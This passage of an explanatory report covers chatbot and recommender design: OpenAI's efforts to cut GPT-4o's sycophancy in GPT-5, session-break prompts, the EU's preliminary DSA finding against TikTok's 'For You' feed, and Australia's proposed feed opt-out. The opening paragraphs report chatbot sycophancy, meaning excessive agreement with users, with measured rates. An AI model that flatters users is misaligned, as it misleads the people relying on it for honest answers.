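Developers have also changed how chatbots reply. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to agree less readily. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy was less common than with a recent version of GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

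These figures cover only what the chatbot wrote, not its effects on users. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests a modest benefit. People who used a neutral chatbot ended up slightly more satisfied with their social lives than those who used a sycophantic one, though just as certain of their views. But many users complained about losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

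OpenAI also began to suggest breaks during long ChatGPT sessions that August. Such a prompt follows habit theory by interrupting an automatic response, but the user can close it with one tap. EU investigators found TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because they were also easy to dismiss, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were harder to dismiss, because changes to them took effect only the next day.

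### The European Commission and TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the Digital Services Act. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a reinforcing loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The Commission calls this design potentially harmful when users get "endless and repeated exposure" to content about sadness, isolation or body image.

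The case rests on two articles of the Act. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including how their recommenders influence those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither adequately. Because the alleged breach concerns how TikTok handled risk, the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill.

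*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, in which the company acknowledges that repeatedly viewing permitted videos may harm wellbeing. TikTok's main protection is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it removed. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works. Isola adds that TikTok measures user controls by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

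The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full press release, in which the Commission asks the company to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission objects that the algorithm now gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something.

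Removing viewing time from the signals TikTok uses to recommend videos would close one route into a rabbit hole. A person who cannot look away from videos about weight loss would no longer receive more of them simply for watching. Someone who also pressed "like" would still receive more, unless TikTok changed how it used likes too. The feed would probably get worse for people who watch without pressing any buttons, because TikTok would have much less information about what they prefer. YouTube adopted watch time after finding that clicks were a poor guide to what people watched.

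TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover.

Outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence well. Martin reports that officials obtained internal documents and studied some 20,000 videos with mental health and design specialists, but kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them. The officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, and argued that the harm comes from repetition. Pecher and colleagues' audit suggests that the loop is stronger for some topics than others, so results for one kind of video may not apply to another. Counting similar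 videos also cannot show whether videos about sadness make people unhappy or whether unhappy people look for them.

TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld its changes meant to limit repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of users. Comparing that group with everyone else could show whether the changes worked, but withholding them left millions of people without a protection that TikTok thought worth building. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, although a single case cannot establish what the protection would have changed.

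Officials said the investigation directly inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Depending on the final wording, "solely" might still allow a platform to give engagement 95% of the weight and a survey 5%.

### Australia's choice of feed

Australia proposes to let people decline personalised recommendations. The government released the plan, called "My Feed, My Way", with a draft law on 8 September 2026. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). Users over 16 could choose a feed with personalised recommendations or one limited to the friends and creators they follow. Breaches of the draft's wider duty of care could bring penalties of up to A$109.2 million.

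EU law already requires very large platforms to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender. The notification is the more interesting part of the Australian plan because it reaches people who would never look for the setting. It also lets them choose before the first video starts, when they are most likely to decide on reflection rather than impulse. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred algorithmic recommendations to be off by default.

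In *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, Angus, Burgess and Third (2026) welcome the duty of care but object to the idea that algorithms are bad in themselves. They also note that the draft does not yet specify the "user empowerment tools" it requires. The experiments on Facebook and X give further reasons for caution about an off switch. Facebook's chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources, and switching off X's ranking did not reverse its apparent effect on opinions, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. An off switch may do more for new users, who have not yet followed accounts because of the ranking.

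### The case for leaving feeds alone

Recommenders save people the work of searching. Without one, a Portuguese speaker in Perth may never find the few creators who make videos about both Portuguese cooking and Australian vegetables, and a feed limited to followed accounts shows a newcomer almost nothing. People in Guess and colleagues' experiment spent less time on Facebook without its ranking. That was probably a loss for some of them, though critics of feeds may count it as a success.

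Critics also consider it paternalistic to ask regulators to decide which enjoyment is genuine. In *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*, the lawyer Edward Taelman describes the Commission as having told TikTok to "design a less 'attractive' app" in its earlier finding on addictive design. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 42% of people said they used their phones the right amount. They can ignore an optional time limit, but a ban on using viewing time in recommendations would change the feed for everybody, including people who like it as it is.

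There is also little evidence that these interventions benefit users. Removing Facebook's ranking for three months did not detectably change political attitudes, and paying people to use social media less improved their wellbeing only modestly. Trattner favours stronger controls but accepts that showing a control works as promised would not show that it reduces polarisation or improves mental health.

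These objections have less force against narrow changes. When Kalimeris and colleagues showed fewer borderline videos to people who had been seeing a great many, those users interacted slightly more with the platform. Population averages are also weak evidence about someone whose feed has filled with videos about self-starvation. But to help that person without changing everyone's feed, a platform has to infer who is vulnerable, which means collecting and acting on some of the most sensitive information it could hold.
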